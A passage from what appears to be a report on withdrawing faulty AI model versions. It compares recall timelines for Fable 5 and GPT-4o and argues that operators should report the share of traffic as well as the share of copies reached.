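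| Share of copies reached | Not published | Not published |
| Time to a tested replacement | Opus 4.8 was already in service; the repaired Fable 5 took nearly nineteen days | About a day, by restoring the earlier version |

OpenAI itself published the dates for GPT-4o. For Fable 5, the hours come from the government's letter and Willison's test, while accounts such as *Fable's Return and Fallout* give only dates.

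The share of copies reached is the hardest to measure because it requires a complete inventory. Operators should also report the share of traffic, since an operator that has switched off 49 of 50 copies has reached 98% of them, but the last one might handle half the traffic. The closest published example is Anthropic's account of its 2025 routing fault, which gives separate repair dates for its own platform and its partners'.
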